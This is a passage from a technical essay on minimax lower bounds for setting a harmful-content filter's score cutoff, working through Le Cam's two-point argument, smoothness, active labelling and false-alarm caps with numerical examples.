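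With 1,000 examples, ε is about 0.114. Around 229 messages have scores within the bump, and in population A about half of them are harmful. Population B has six or seven more harmful ones on average, but the count varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 7.5. The table compares the resulting bound with the accuracy the operator gets in population A by counting errors.

| n | Distance between the best cutoffs | Error no method avoids (probability at least 1/4) | Standard deviation when counting errors |
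|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.051 |
| 100,000 | 0.0082 | 0.0041 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0038 | 0.0019 | 0.0051 |

An operator needs at least about 56,000 labelled examples to keep the error below 0.005 with probability above 3/4 in A and in every B of this kind.

Unlabelled traffic doesn't lower the bound, though companies usually have far more of it than labelled examples. A and B have exactly the same distribution of scores and differ only in their labels, so an operator could not tell A from B even from the scores of a billion unlabelled messages.

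Kandasamy uses a similar triangular bump for the related problem of estimating a curve's height at a single point when the curve's slope has a known limit. There too, the relative entropy is proportional to the cube of the bump's height, and the error shrinks as n^(-1/3). Few examples lie close to the point, and those further away may be misleading. An operator looking for a cutoff has the same difficulty, because an error in the height of the probability curve near t* becomes an error in where the curve crosses the required level.

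### Why this bump, and how tight the bound is

The bump's height is half its half-width because this ratio gives the strongest bound. A triangle of height h and half-width w moves the cutoff by hw/(h + w) and has a relative entropy of about 4h²w/3 per example. With 1,000 examples and a total relative entropy of 1/2, a triangle with h = w/2 moves the cutoff by 0.038. A flatter one with h = w/10 moves it by about 0.030, because a wide bump must be very low for the operator to miss it. A steeper one with h = 5w moves it by about 0.021, because the cutoff cannot leave the narrow part of the score range that the bump covers.

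The bound is lower than it could be, for two reasons. First, Pinsker's inequality gives a total variation distance of 0.5 between the evaluation sets, but the true distance is about 0.38. Using the true distance raises the probability of the error from 25% to about 31%. Second, the triangle has gentle slopes, and rougher curves give a larger bound. Suppose that in B the probability of harm jumps to just above one half at a score of 0.5 − s, stays there until 0.5, and otherwise equals the score. The best cutoffs are then s apart, and the relative entropy is about 2s³/3 per example. With 1,000 examples, this forces an error of about 0.045 with probability at least 1/4.

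The difference is large in terms of sample size, because the constant is cubed. For an error below 0.005 with probability above 3/4, the pair with the jump gives a lower bound of about 750,000 examples, instead of 56,000. In population A, the method of counting errors achieves this accuracy with about 1.7 million examples, so no method that has to work for both populations can reduce that number by much more than half. But the exact cutoff hardly matters in the population with the jump, since nearly half of the messages just above it are benign and moving it to 0.5 adds almost no misclassifications.

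### Unequal costs

So far a miss and a false alarm have had the same weight. If their weights differ, the best cutoff lies where the probability of harm reaches p* = c0/(c0 + c1), and one can put the bump there. Let k again be the slope of the probability of harm per unit share of traffic. The relative entropy of a label is now about Δ²/(2p*(1 − p*)), and the best triangle gives an unavoidable error of

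0.19 × (4p*(1 − p*) / (k²n))^(1/3)

as a share of traffic, again with probability at least 1/4. This original calculation gives the same expression as the earlier formula for the standard deviation when counting errors, with 0.19 in place of 0.51. The advantage of a sharp filter is therefore as real for other methods as it is for counting errors. When p* is very small, the approximation is accurate only if n is much larger than k/p*², because otherwise the bump is higher than the probability it is added to.

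*Minimax Lower Bounds for Cost Sensitive Classification* (Kamalaruban and Williamson, 2018) derives lower bounds on the excess cost when the two types of error have unequal costs, in a more general setting where the operator chooses among many possible classifiers. It also reduces the problem to hypothesis tests, and its bounds depend on how much of the data lies close to the boundary between the two decisions.

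### The theorem for smooth score curves

Merkl and Mohammadi prove the cube-root bound for a broad class of populations. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and a miss counts as much as a false alarm. The densities of harmful and benign scores, each multiplied by its share of the traffic, have continuous slopes. They cross exactly once, strictly between 0 and 1, and the harmful curve has the larger slope there. Population A belongs to this class. Population B does too if we round off the corners of its triangle, which can change the numbers by as little as we like.

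Two populations count as close if both the heights and the slopes of their curves are close everywhere. An open set U is a collection that contains, along with each population, all others within some small distance of it. Theorem 1.1 then reads as follows. For every nonempty open set U there is a constant c1 > 0 such that, for every δ up to 1/4 and every method,

the largest probability over U of an error above c1 × |log(11δ)|^(1/3) × n^(-1/3)

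is at least δ in the limit of large n.

Their proof follows the same steps as the example. For any population in U, they change the probability of harm by adding a smooth bump whose height and width are proportional to ε, and they leave the distribution of scores unchanged. This moves the best cutoff by order ε, and the relative entropy is of order ε³. As printed, the proof covers only δ below 1/11, because it requires the relative entropy to be at most ½ × log(1/(11δ)), a limit that is negative for larger δ. Le Cam's lemma with Pinsker's inequality covers the remaining values if c1 is small enough.

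The logarithm in the theorem concerns rare, large errors. Solving for δ shows that the probability of an error above T × n^(-1/3) is at least of order exp(−(T/c1)³). Chernoff's distribution, which describes the error when the cutoff is chosen by counting errors, also has tails that fall off as the exponential of a cube. Other methods can improve the constant in the exponent but not the cube. Pinsker's inequality can't be used here because it gives no information once the total relative entropy is above 2. Rogers derives a bound that holds at any value, which is that at least one of a test's two error probabilities is at least ¼ × exp(−n × KL). Doubling ε in the example with 1,000 messages makes the total relative entropy 4, so for some population the error reaches 0.038 with a probability of at least about 0.5%.

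Corollary 1.4 extends the result to the excess cost, which grows with the square of the error in the cutoff. For some constant c2 > 0, the largest probability over U that the excess cost exceeds c2 × |log(11δ)|^(2/3) × n^(-2/3) is at least δ in the limit. In the example, an error of 0.019 raises the cost by at least 0.00036 in either population, which is 0.14% of the minimum cost in A. The theory guarantees only this small loss at this sample size, while counting errors has a mean excess cost of 0.0026, about seven times as much.

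The restriction to small open sets matters because Merkl and Mohammadi's whole class includes populations whose curves cross at a very small angle, so that the probability of harm hardly changes near the best cutoff. For any fixed n, one can choose an angle so small that the labels give almost no information about where the curves cross. The worst-case error over the whole class therefore doesn't shrink as n grows. The cube root is the right rate once a lower limit on the angle excludes these populations.

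### The general form of the argument

The same reasoning applies to many other quantities estimated from data. Donoho and Liu (1991), in *Geometrizing Rates of Convergence, II*, express it through the modulus of continuity ω(r), the largest difference in the quantity of interest between two populations whose Hellinger distance is at most r. Hellinger distance, like relative entropy, measures how much two populations differ, and its square is about half the relative entropy when they are similar. With n examples, populations closer than about n^(-1/2) are hard to tell apart, so no method can have a worst-case error much smaller than ω(n^(-1/2)).

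If we are estimating the probability that a coin lands heads, the Hellinger distance between two coins is proportional to the difference in their probabilities of heads. The modulus is therefore proportional to r, and the error is of order n^(-1/2). If we are estimating the cutoff, the bump moves the crossing by an amount proportional to ε, while the Hellinger distance grows only as ε^(3/2). The modulus is then proportional to r^(2/3), and setting r = n^(-1/2) gives an error of order n^(-1/3).

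A lower bound of this kind could be far too low, because estimating a quantity may be much harder than choosing between two candidates. Donoho and Liu show that when the quantity depends linearly on the distribution and the class of distributions is convex, the best worst-case error is within a constant factor of what the modulus predicts. They prove the same for three nonlinear problems, including the location of a density's peak. Merkl and Mohammadi point out that the crossing point of two densities is a different case, so Donoho and Liu's result doesn't cover it directly. But choosing a cutoff by counting errors achieves the rate n^(-1/3), so the hardest pair gives the right order here as well.

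*Smooth Discrimination Analysis* (Mammen and Tsybakov, 1999) gives an earlier bound for classifying points in two or more dimensions. It treats the problem as estimating the region where one density is higher than the other. The boundary of this region is a curve or a surface, and an estimate can be wrong at many places along it, so two populations are too few. The proof instead places a row of small bumps along the boundary, each of which may be present or absent, and shows that no method can detect most of them. In one dimension the boundary is a single point, so two populations are enough, one with a bump and one without.

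Merkl and Mohammadi apply this earlier result to a single score and obtain a worst-case average error of order n^(-1/3). They also prove that the bound holds within arbitrarily small sets of populations.

Mammen and Tsybakov assume that harmful and benign examples come in separate samples, which is how developers often build evaluation sets. Their rates depend on the size of the smaller sample, so if a developer has 500 harmful examples and 100,000 benign ones, the 500 determine the order of the error.

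### Whether the worst case applies to one's own filter

An operator may object that this argument concerns a worst case. No adversary chooses the score distribution of a safety filter, and nobody has a particular reason to expect a bump exactly at the cutoff.

However, the bumps are small and can sit on top of any population in the class. Since Theorem 1.1 holds for every open set U, U can be the set of populations whose curves are almost identical to those of the operator's filter. With 1,000 labelled examples, the operator in the example cannot reliably tell whether the true probability of harm at a score of 0.5 is 50% or nearly 56%. If the operator is confident there is no bump, that confidence has to come from something other than the evaluation set, such as knowledge of how the classifier produces its scores.

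Such knowledge lowers the bound, but slowly. Suppose the operator knows the height and slope of the probability curve to within 0.01 everywhere. Any bump must then be very flat, and with a million examples the unavoidable error is about 0.0008 instead of 0.0019. The bound shrinks roughly as the cube root of the tolerance, so knowing the slope a thousand times more precisely lowers it by a factor of ten. These flat bumps are also wide, and with fewer than about 30,000 examples they would not fit into the score range. But an operator who knows this much could place the cutoff to within about 0.01 without labelling anything.

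A harder version of the objection is that the worst population changes as n grows, because the bump shrinks, while a real filter has only one population. Merkl and Mohammadi's Theorem 1.2, the earlier result for fixed distributions, answers this objection for rates strictly faster than n^(-1/3). It too holds in every open set U, so every population in the class has fixed populations arbitrarily close to it on which a given method fails to achieve such a rate.

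The proof shows that these populations are typical in a topological sense. If a method keeps to the faster rate on a population, with probability at least 3/4, at every sample size from m onwards, then arbitrarily close to that population there are others, with ever smaller bumps, on which the method fails at some larger sample size. The populations on which it succeeds for a given m therefore don't fill any open region, however small. By Baire's theorem, a result from topology, the populations on which it succeeds for some m don't fill one either. This is the sense in which failure is typical, and it gives no probability that a particular company's filter is among the failures.

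Merkl and Mohammadi show that the failures need not occur at every sample size, using a method that ignores the data. For n from 1,024 to 2,047, the method outputs 0, then 1/1,024, then 2/1,024 and so on, and at 2,048 it starts again from 0 with steps half as large. Wherever the best cutoff is, the output comes within 2/n of it once in every such pass. They compare the method to a collection of stopped clocks, one for each minute of the day, of which one is always right to within a minute. The method is useless in practice because the operator never knows when its output is right.

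For a single fixed population, Theorem 1.3 gives a family of methods that can make the constant in front of n^(-1/3) as small as one likes. The operator splits the evaluation set in half and uses one half to find a provisional cutoff by counting errors. From the other half, they take the examples that score within L × n^(-1/3) of this cutoff, code harmful as +1 and benign as −1, and fit a straight line to these labels. The new cutoff is the score at which the line crosses zero.

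The number of examples in the window is proportional to L × n^(2/3), so the noise in the line's height is of order n^(-1/3)/√L. Quadrupling L therefore halves the error, provided that the probability of harm is close to a straight line throughout the window. For any fixed population with smooth curves, this holds once n is large enough, because the window shrinks as n grows, but no single n is large enough for every such population. Merkl and Mohammadi recommend the method over counting errors when the smoothness assumptions seem reasonable, but warn that a very large L may not make sense for a given n.

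With 1,000 examples from population A, a window reaching 0.3 to either side of the provisional cutoff gives a standard deviation of about 0.03, compared with 0.051 for counting errors. This is an original calculation, and it favours the method because the probability of harm in A is exactly a straight line. In population B, the line smooths out the bump, so its estimates centre on about 0.489, while the best cutoff is 0.462. The operator therefore gains precision in A but introduces a systematic error of about 0.027 in B, and cannot reliably tell from the 1,000 examples which population they have.

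## When the cube-root limit holds and when it can be beaten

Le Cam's argument gives a cube-root limit because an operator with n labels cannot rule out a small bump in the probability of harm near the cutoff. The limit is lower if the operator can assume there are no such bumps, or can collect labels in a way that makes the bumps easier to detect.

In the running example, scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the probability of harm equals the score. The best cutoff is 0.5, and estimating it by counting errors on 1,000 labelled messages gives a standard deviation of 0.051. All figures for this example and its variants are original calculations.

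### Smoother score curves

The cube-root bound uses a triangular bump whose slope stays within the limit on how steep the score curves can be, so its height can grow in proportion to its half-width w. If the operator also knows how sharply the curves can bend, the bump has to rise and fall gradually, and its height can grow only as w². In general, if the first β derivatives of the curves stay within known limits, the height is at most proportional to w^β.

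The bump moves the crossing by about its own height. The information per label is proportional to the square of the height times the width, which is w^(2β+1). Nobody can reliably detect the bump while n × w^(2β+1) stays below a constant, so w can be of order n^(-1/(2β+1)), and

unavoidable error ∝ w^β = n^(-β/(2β+1)).

The exponent is 1/3 for β = 1 and 2/5 for β = 2, and it approaches 1/2 as β grows. Halving the error takes eight times the data when β = 1 and about 5.7 times when β = 2, and the factor stays above four for every β.

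The improvement is small at realistic sample sizes. Suppose that in the running example the slope of the probability curve can change by at most 1 per unit of score. This assumption lowers the unavoidable error from 0.019 to about 0.015 with 1,000 labels, and from 0.0019 to about 0.0010 with a million.

Feng, Ning and Zhao (2019), in *Nonregular and Minimax Estimation of Individualized Thresholds in High Dimension*, prove that a practical method achieves this rate and that no method can improve on it by more than a logarithmic factor. They let the cutoff depend on other features of the case, just as a clinician might use a different cutoff for older patients. If only s of the d features matter, the error is of order (s log d / n)^(β/(2β+1)). Their lower bound requires β above 1. For β = 1 and a single cutoff, the bound of Merkl and Mohammadi applies.

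Feng and colleagues smooth the count of errors by making each message's loss change gradually over a band of width δ, rather than jump as the cutoff passes the message's score. A wider band averages over more labels, which lowers the noise, about 1/√(nδ), but it also blurs the curves more, which raises the bias, of order δ^β. The noise and bias balance when δ is of order n^(-1/(2β+1)).

In the running example, a band that extends 0.3 to either side of the cutoff gives a standard deviation of about 0.020 with 1,000 labels, less than half that from counting errors. The estimate is unbiased because the probability of harm is linear in the score. If the slope changed by 1 per unit of score, the same band would shift the estimated cutoff by about 0.015, and adding labels without narrowing the band would not reduce this bias.

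A smooth loss that stays the same as n grows can therefore give the wrong cutoff even with unlimited data. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a case where a label is positive exactly when a measurement exceeds a feature Z, which is either 0.5 or 5. Using Z as the cutoff makes no errors, but minimising the hinge loss or the exponential loss, as two popular classification methods do, gives some other multiple of Z.

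The right band width depends on β, which the operator doesn't know. Feng and colleagues use Lepski's method, which tries widths of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. It selects the widest band whose cutoff agrees, to within the expected noise, with the cutoffs from all narrower bands. This achieves the same rate up to a logarithmic factor.

Smoothing, unlike counting errors, depends on the scale of the score. Many filters give most messages scores very close to 0 or 1, so a band of 0.1 near either end mixes messages with very different probabilities of harm. Converting the scores to log-odds before smoothing spreads these messages out and may change the selected cutoff.

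### A formula for the score curves

If the operator knows that both score curves are bell-shaped, only their centres and widths are unknown, and a local bump is impossible. Moving the crossing by a distance d requires shifting or stretching a whole curve by an amount proportional to d. This changes the probability of harm at nearly every score, so nearly every label is informative. The information per label is proportional to d² instead of d³, so the error shrinks as n^(-1/2).

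Yuan and colleagues achieve this rate with a weaker assumption. Their density-ratio model leaves the benign curve f0 free and assumes a formula only for the ratio of the curves:

log(f1/f0) = a + b × q(score),

where the analyst chooses the function q in advance. Fitting this model amounts to a logistic regression of the labels on q(score). They estimate the cutoff that maximises the Youden index, which lies where a + b × q(score) = 0. For other weights, the right-hand side would be log(w0/w1). They prove that the error in the cutoff is of order n^(-1/2) and follows a bell curve in large samples, so the usual confidence intervals are valid.

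In the running example, the model is exactly right if q is the log-odds of the score. The standard deviation of the estimated cutoff is then about 0.019 with 1,000 labels and 0.0019 with 100,000. Setting the cutoff by counting errors would take nearly 19,000 labels to reach 0.019.

The model also reduces bias in the measured performance. In the simulation where trying every cutoff overstated the Youden index by 40%, the density-ratio estimate was only 4% too high and had about half the mean squared error. But Yuan and colleagues gave their method the correct q in these simulations, and an operator can't count on knowing it.

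If the formula is wrong, the fitted cutoff converges to the wrong value. Suppose that benign scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow one centred on 2 with standard deviation 1.5. The operator gives false positives ten times the weight of misses and wrongly assumes that both curves have the same standard deviation. With equal numbers of harmful and benign examples, the fitted cutoff converges to 2.87, while the best cutoff is 2.34. This raises the miss rate from 59% to 72% and the weighted error by about 8%, and labelling more examples does not help. Choosing the cutoff by counting errors avoids this bias. Adding the squared score to the density-ratio model would also solve the problem here, because the log-ratio of two bell curves is a quadratic function of the score.

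### Steep and flat crossings

The cube-root limit also assumes that the probability of harm has a nonzero slope where it crosses p*, the level at which the filter should act. Castro and Nowak's *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* describes other kinds of crossing with a number κ. At a distance d from the best cutoff, the probability of harm differs from p* by an amount proportional to d^(κ−1), so the excess loss from placing the cutoff there is proportional to d^κ. A crossing with a nonzero slope has κ = 2, a sudden jump has κ = 1, and a curve that flattens out as it crosses has κ above 2.

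Moving the crossing by d in Le Cam's construction requires changing the probability of harm by about d^(κ−1) over a stretch of width d. The information per label is therefore proportional to d^(2κ−2) × d = d^(2κ−1), and the unavoidable error in the cutoff is of order n^(-1/(2κ−1)). *An Analysis of Active Learning With Uniform Feature Noise* (Ramdas, Póczos and colleagues, 2015) states this rate. Castro and Nowak give the corresponding rate for the excess risk, n^(-κ/(2κ−1)).

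| Crossing | κ | Error in the cutoff | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 1 | n^(-1) | n^(-1) |
| Ordinary slope | 2 | n^(-1/3) | n^(-2/3) |
| Flat, cubic | 4 | n^(-1/7) | n^(-4/7) |

A jump in the probability of harm is easy to locate. If the probability is 25% below a score of 0.5 and 75% above it, harmful labels are clearly more common above the jump, and the cutoff with the fewest errors is usually within a few examples of it. With 1,000 labels, that is a distance of a few thousandths. Any κ below 1.5 gives a faster rate than n^(-1/2), and smoothness alone cannot give a rate that fast.

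Castro and Nowak think κ = 2 is the most likely case in practice, because measurement noise turns a jump into a slope. A filter's score is usually a noisy measurement, since rewording a message can change it. A jump also helps only if it passes through p*. If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, a jump from 25% to 75% doesn't help, because the operator needs to find where the probability of harm passes 0.1%.

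Ramdas and colleagues study what happens when noise of known width σ blurs a jump. The error stays of order 1/n if σ is smaller than 1/n, and is otherwise of order √(σ/n). For a fixed σ this is the n^(-1/2) rate, even though the blurred curve has an ordinary slope. They avoid the cube-root rate by assuming that the curve is symmetric around the cutoff over the width of the noise, which rules out the bump. A filter's scores may not have this symmetry.

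For a flat crossing, suppose scores are again evenly spread but the probability of harm at a score x is 0.5 + 4(x − 0.5)³. The lowest possible error rate is 37.5%, and any cutoff between 0.3 and 0.7 is within about 0.3 percentage points of it. Balancing the cost difference against the noise gives a typical error in the cutoff's location of about 0.3 with 1,000 labels and 0.11 with a million. The best cutoff is therefore almost impossible to locate precisely, but cutoffs near it have almost the same weighted cost.

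The miss rate and the false-positive rate still depend heavily on the cutoff. The miss rate is 18% at a cutoff of 0.3 and 58% at 0.7, while the false-positive rate is 58% at 0.3 and 18% at 0.7. An operator with a flat crossing should choose between such cutoffs on other grounds, such as a limit on one of the error rates.

### Scores with few distinct values

Some filters have only about ten possible scores, for example when a language model rates messages from 1 to 10, so the operator has only about ten cutoffs to choose from. The cube-root theorem doesn't apply to these filters because it assumes that scores have a density.

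Le Cam's bump also can no longer be narrower than one score value, so changing the best cutoff requires moving the probability of harm at some value past p*. If that probability is clearly different from p* at every value, the two populations differ by a fixed amount per label, and the chance of picking the wrong cutoff falls exponentially with n. If it is very close to p* at one value, there may not be enough data to tell which side it is on, but flagging messages with that score then has nearly the same expected loss as passing them.

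Suppose that the scores in the running example take only the values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, each for a tenth of the traffic. The best rule flags messages scoring 0.55 or more. The operator will prefer the next cutoff up only if most of the sampled messages scoring 0.55 are benign, although 55% of all messages with that score are harmful. With 1,000 labels, about 100 messages have that score, and most of them are benign in about 16% of samples. The opposite error can happen at 0.45, so the operator picks a wrong cutoff in about 30% of samples. With 10,000 labels, the operator does so in fewer than 0.2% of samples.

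A wrong choice adds one percentage point to the error rate, so with 1,000 labels the mean excess is about 0.3 points. The continuous score has a mean excess of 0.26 points, so the coarse score makes the choice no easier at this sample size. With 10,000 labels, the mean excess is almost zero for the coarse score and about 0.06 points for the continuous score.

A coarse score may not offer a good cutoff. If unequal costs put the best cutoff at 0.55 on the continuous scale, the operator can only choose between 0.5 and 0.6. Either choice adds about 0.0025 to the weighted cost, with the two costs scaled to add up to 2 as in the running example, and more labels cannot reduce this loss.

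### Choosing which messages to label

The cube-root bound assumes that the operator labels a random sample, most of which lies far from the cutoff. Unlabelled traffic doesn't lower the bound by itself, but it lets the operator use active learning, which means sending reviewers the messages whose labels would be most informative.

Castro and Nowak, in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, show how choosing which examples to label changes the two-point argument. Two populations whose cutoffs are d apart can be identical except on a stretch of width d. In a random sample, only a fraction d of the labels fall on this stretch, but an operator who chooses the examples can put all of them there. This raises the total information from order n × d^(2κ−1) to order n × d^(2κ−2). For an ordinary crossing (κ = 2), the limit on the error falls from n^(-1/3) to n^(-1/2), and the limit on the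 excess risk falls from n^(-2/3) to n^(-1).

Their procedure builds on a noisy version of binary search. For a jump, it works as follows:

1. Start with a probability distribution for the cutoff that is even over the whole score range.
2. Label a message whose score is at the median of this distribution.
3. If the message is harmful, the cutoff is more likely to lie below it, so raise the probability there and lower it above. If the message is benign, do the reverse.
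4. Repeat until the labels run out, and use the final median as the cutoff.

If the probability of harm jumps from 25% to 75% at the cutoff, a harmful label at a score of 0.5 raises the probability that the cutoff is below 0.5 from 50% to 75%. The next message to label is then at a score of about 0.33. A version that places all labels on a grid has an average error of at most √2 × exp(−nc²/2), where n is the number of labels and c is the gap between the probability of harm and one half. With c = 0.25, this bound is below 0.003 for 200 labels and below 0.00001 for 400.

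An ordinary crossing is harder because labels close to the cutoff are nearly coin tosses. Castro and Nowak therefore space the grid points so that most are far enough from the cutoff to be informative. One grid point may still lie almost exactly on the cutoff, so they divide the labels among three slightly shifted grids and accept a location on which at least two agree. The resulting error is of order √(log n / n), which is optimal up to the logarithm.

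Castro and Nowak admit that this design wastes labels. Even with a simpler formula that ignores the possibility of a grid point on the cutoff, the grid spacing in the running example would be about 0.3 for 1,000 labels and 0.014 for a million. By comparison, counting errors on a million random labels gives a standard deviation of 0.005. They also simulated a version that wastes fewer labels, averaging 1,000 runs with a probability of harm that rose linearly. Its excess cost was lower than with random labels at every sample size they tried, and fell at the predicted rate of 1/n.

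*Algorithmic Connections Between Active Learning and Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Ramdas and Singh, 2015) gives a procedure that an operator could follow more easily. The operator labels messages spread evenly over a window of scores, picks the cutoff with the fewest errors, then repeats this in a window half as wide, centred on that cutoff. The procedure achieves the optimal rates up to logarithmic factors, and the operator doesn't need to know κ.

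Labelling in even two rounds makes the estimated cutoff more precise. In the running example, if the operator labels 50,000 random messages and then another 50,000 that score within 0.05 of the provisional cutoff, the labels near the cutoff are as dense as in a random sample of 550,000. The standard deviation is then 0.006, compared with 0.011 for 100,000 random labels. With only 1,000 labels in total, the first round is less precise, so the second has to cover a wider range of scores. If that range extends 0.2 to either side of the provisional cutoff, the standard deviation falls only from 0.051 to 0.043.

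Active labelling combines well with coarse scores. If the operator in the ten-value example knew that the only open question was whether to flag or pass the values 0.45 and 0.55, they could use all 1,000 labels on those two values. The chance of a wrong choice would fall from about 30% to 2.5%.

Hanneke and Yang's *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) proves a similar advantage for a broad range of classifiers. Under noise conditions like those κ describes, active learning always needs fewer labels than random sampling once the required accuracy is high enough. In practice, active learning can do worse, and Castro and Nowak warn that a few misleading early labels often send existing methods in the wrong direction.

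Labels near the cutoff also give a poor estimate of error rates. Reviewers never see most of the clearly harmful and clearly benign messages, so these labels are little help in estimating the overall miss rate unless the operator adds a random sample. And if the filter should act when the probability of harm is 1 in 1,001, a thousand labelled messages near the cutoff will include only about one harmful message.

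### Several cutoffs from one evaluation set

Many filters need more than one cutoff, such as one per language. If the operator divides n labels equally among K groups, each cutoff has n/K labels, so its error rises by a factor of K^(1/3) and the excess loss within each group rises by a factor of K^(2/3). With eight languages, the error in each cutoff doubles and the excess loss within each language quadruples. Restoring the original precision takes eight times as many labels in total.

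The operator doesn't have to divide the labels this way among categories of harm, because reviewers can check each message for every category. But a message that is harmful in one category is usually benign in the others, so each cutoff still depends on its own small set of harmful examples. With thirteen categories and independent errors, there is about an even chance that at least one cutoff lies outside its 95% range.

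Separate cutoffs are worthwhile only if the groups differ enough. Suppose ten groups resemble the running example and each has 100 of the 1,000 labels. A separate cutoff has a mean excess cost of about 0.012. A shared cutoff has a mean excess cost of about 0.0026 plus the square of its distance from the group's own best cutoff. Separate cutoffs are therefore better only for groups whose best cutoff is more than about 0.1 from the shared one. The method of Feng and colleagues is a compromise that adjusts one cutoff for the few features that matter.

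Sometimes a fairness rule determines the cutoffs. In *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) study classifiers whose acceptance rates for two groups may differ by at most a stated amount. A filter operator might likewise require that messages in two languages be flagged at similar rates. If the most accurate classifier breaks the rule, the best permitted one raises the cutoff for one group and lowers it for the other until the rates are close enough.

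They prove a lower bound on a version of the excess cost that takes the rule into account. It is proportional to

n^(-(γ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(-(γ+1)/(2γ)),

where d is the number of features, β measures smoothness as before, and a larger γ means that fewer cases lie close to the cutoffs. The left term comes from estimating the probabilities and the right one from having to find cutoffs that satisfy the rule. Zeng and colleagues use Le Cam's method for the right term, with two similar populations that require different cutoffs.

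The right-hand term worsens the rate only if γ exceeds 1 + d/(2β). For a single score, the paper's other conditions allow this only when β is below one half, where the curves are too rough to have slopes. With β = 1 and an ordinary crossing, the terms are n^(-2/3) and n^(-1), so the rule leaves the rate unchanged. The adjustment to the cutoffs is easy to estimate because it depends on shares of each group's traffic, which the operator can measure with an error of order n^(-1/2). It becomes hard to estimate if the difference between the groups' rates barely changes as the cutoffs move.

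### Checking the assumptions on a real filter

An operator can use unlabelled traffic to check whether the scores are coarse, by counting the distinct scores near the cutoff and the share of messages at each. If a single score there accounts for several percent of the traffic, choosing the cutoff is closer to picking from a short list than to the cube-root case. A histogram of the same scores shows whether any messages score near the cutoff.

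Estimating the slope at the crossing requires labels. The operator can plot the share of harmful messages in successive score ranges, check that it passes p* only once, and fit a line near that point. With 1,000 random labels in the running example, a line fitted within 0.1 of the cutoff gives a slope estimate of 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the crossing could still be flat. Widening the range to 0.2 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.2, but the line may miss a flat stretch in the middle of the range.

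With a large evaluation set, the operator can also estimate the rate directly by choosing a cutoff on each of many small random subsets. For an ordinary crossing, cutoffs from subsets of 800 messages should vary half as much as those from subsets of 100. For a jump, they should vary about an eighth as much, and for the cubic crossing about three quarters as much.

The operator can test a formula for the score curves by comparing its predicted probabilities of harm with the share of harmful examples observed near the cutoff, and by checking whether adding a squared term moves the cutoff. These checks would reveal the mistaken assumption about the two bell curves, but they would not detect a bump small enough for Le Cam's argument.

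The labels can't confirm smoothness for the same reason. Smoothness can fail even when a smoothing method and counting errors give similar cutoffs. With 1,000 labels, the triangular bump would make the two cutoffs differ by only about 0.03 on average, which is less than the standard deviation of the cutoff from counting errors alone.

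## Cutoffs set by a cap on false alarms

An operator who caps the false-positive rate needs no harmful examples to set the cutoff. With m benign examples, the error in the cutoff shrinks as m^(-1/2), faster than the cube-root rate for a cutoff that minimises a weighted loss. But caps are often tight. With a cap of 0.1%, only one benign example in a thousand scores above the right cutoff, so even a large evaluation set can contain little information about where that cutoff is.

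### Why the error shrinks faster

For a cap α, the operator counts down α × m places from the highest benign score. If the resulting cutoff is off by a distance d, the false-positive rate is off by about f0 × d, where f0 is the height of the benign score curve at the cutoff. The share of sampled examples above a given score varies between samples by about √(α/m). Noise can therefore hide the error as long as

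f0 × d ≤ √(α/m), which means d ≤ √(α/m) / f0.

This distance shrinks as m^(-1/2). Under the weighted-cost rule, a shift of d changes the cost in proportion to d², because the cost curve is flat at its minimum. Under a cap on false alarms, the false-positive rate changes in proportion to d, so small errors are easier to detect.

In the toy case with two bell curves, a 0.1% cap on false alarms puts the cutoff at 3.09. The estimated cutoff has a standard deviation of about 0.094 with 10,000 benign examples and about 0.0094 with a million. These figures, and all later ones for the toy case, are original calculations.

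Le Cam's two-point method shows that no other procedure improves on this rate. Suppose that a share α of benign messages score above t in population A, and a share (1 + γ)α in population B, but the score curves otherwise have the same shape on each side of t. Then the only information an example gives about which population it came from is the side of t it falls on, and the relative entropy is about γ²α/2 per example. Moving the cutoff by d requires γα to be about f0 × d, so the relative entropy is proportional to d². It was proportional to d³ in the weighted-cost problem, because only the few examples inside the bump were informative. Under a cap, every benign example is informative, because the cutoff moves only if benign messages move from one side of it to the other.

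### How many benign examples score above the cutoff

If the operator uses the r-th highest of m benign scores as the cutoff, the false-positive rate on future traffic follows a Beta distribution with parameters r and m + 1 − r and mean r/(m + 1). The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why the filter's score distribution doesn't matter. The method uses only the ranks of the scores, so if there are no ties, one can treat the scores as uniformly distributed.

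*FARE* (2026), a paper on identifying image generators, calculates how much the actual false-positive rate can vary under a tight cap. With 10,000 examples and a cap of 0.1%, the cutoff is the tenth-highest score, and the actual rate has a 95% range of 0.048% to 0.171%. Two teams following the same procedure on the same traffic could easily get rates that differ by a factor of two.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the relative standard deviation of the false-positive rate is about 1/√(mα). The product m × α is the expected number of benign examples above the right cutoff. If it is 10, the relative standard deviation is about 32%, and if it is 100, about 10%. So 10,000 benign examples give about the same relative precision for a cap of 0.1% as 200 give for a cap of 5%.

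Measuring the false-positive rate of a fixed cutoff has the same relative error. To know a rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of itself with 95% confidence, the operator needs

1.96 × √(0.001 × 0.999 / m) ≤ 0.0001,

which gives m of about 384,000. The filter would flag about 384 of these examples.

### Telling 0.1% from 0.2%

An operator may only want to know whether a cutoff flags 0.1% of benign messages or 0.2%. On a service with a million benign messages a day, the difference is a thousand false alarms. For flag rates α and 2α, the relative entropy per example is

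α × log(1/2) + (1 − α) × log((1 − α)/(1 − 2α)) ≈ (1 − log 2) × α ≈ 0.31α.

A test can have both error probabilities below 1/4 only if the total variation distance between the distributions of the two evaluation sets is more than 1/2. By Pinsker's inequality, the total relative entropy must then be above 1/2. With α = 0.1%, each benign example adds about 0.00031 to that total, so any such test needs at least about 1,600 benign examples.

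This bound is within a factor of two of the number of examples a simple test requires. With 3,200 examples, the filter flags 3.2 on average if the false-alarm rate is 0.1% and 6.4 if it is 0.2%. An operator who guesses 0.2% whenever the filter flags five or more is wrong 22% of the time when the rate is 0.1% and 24% of the time when it is 0.2%. Because the information per example is proportional to α, a cap one-tenth as large requires ten times as many examples.

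### A cutoff that respects the cap with 95% confidence

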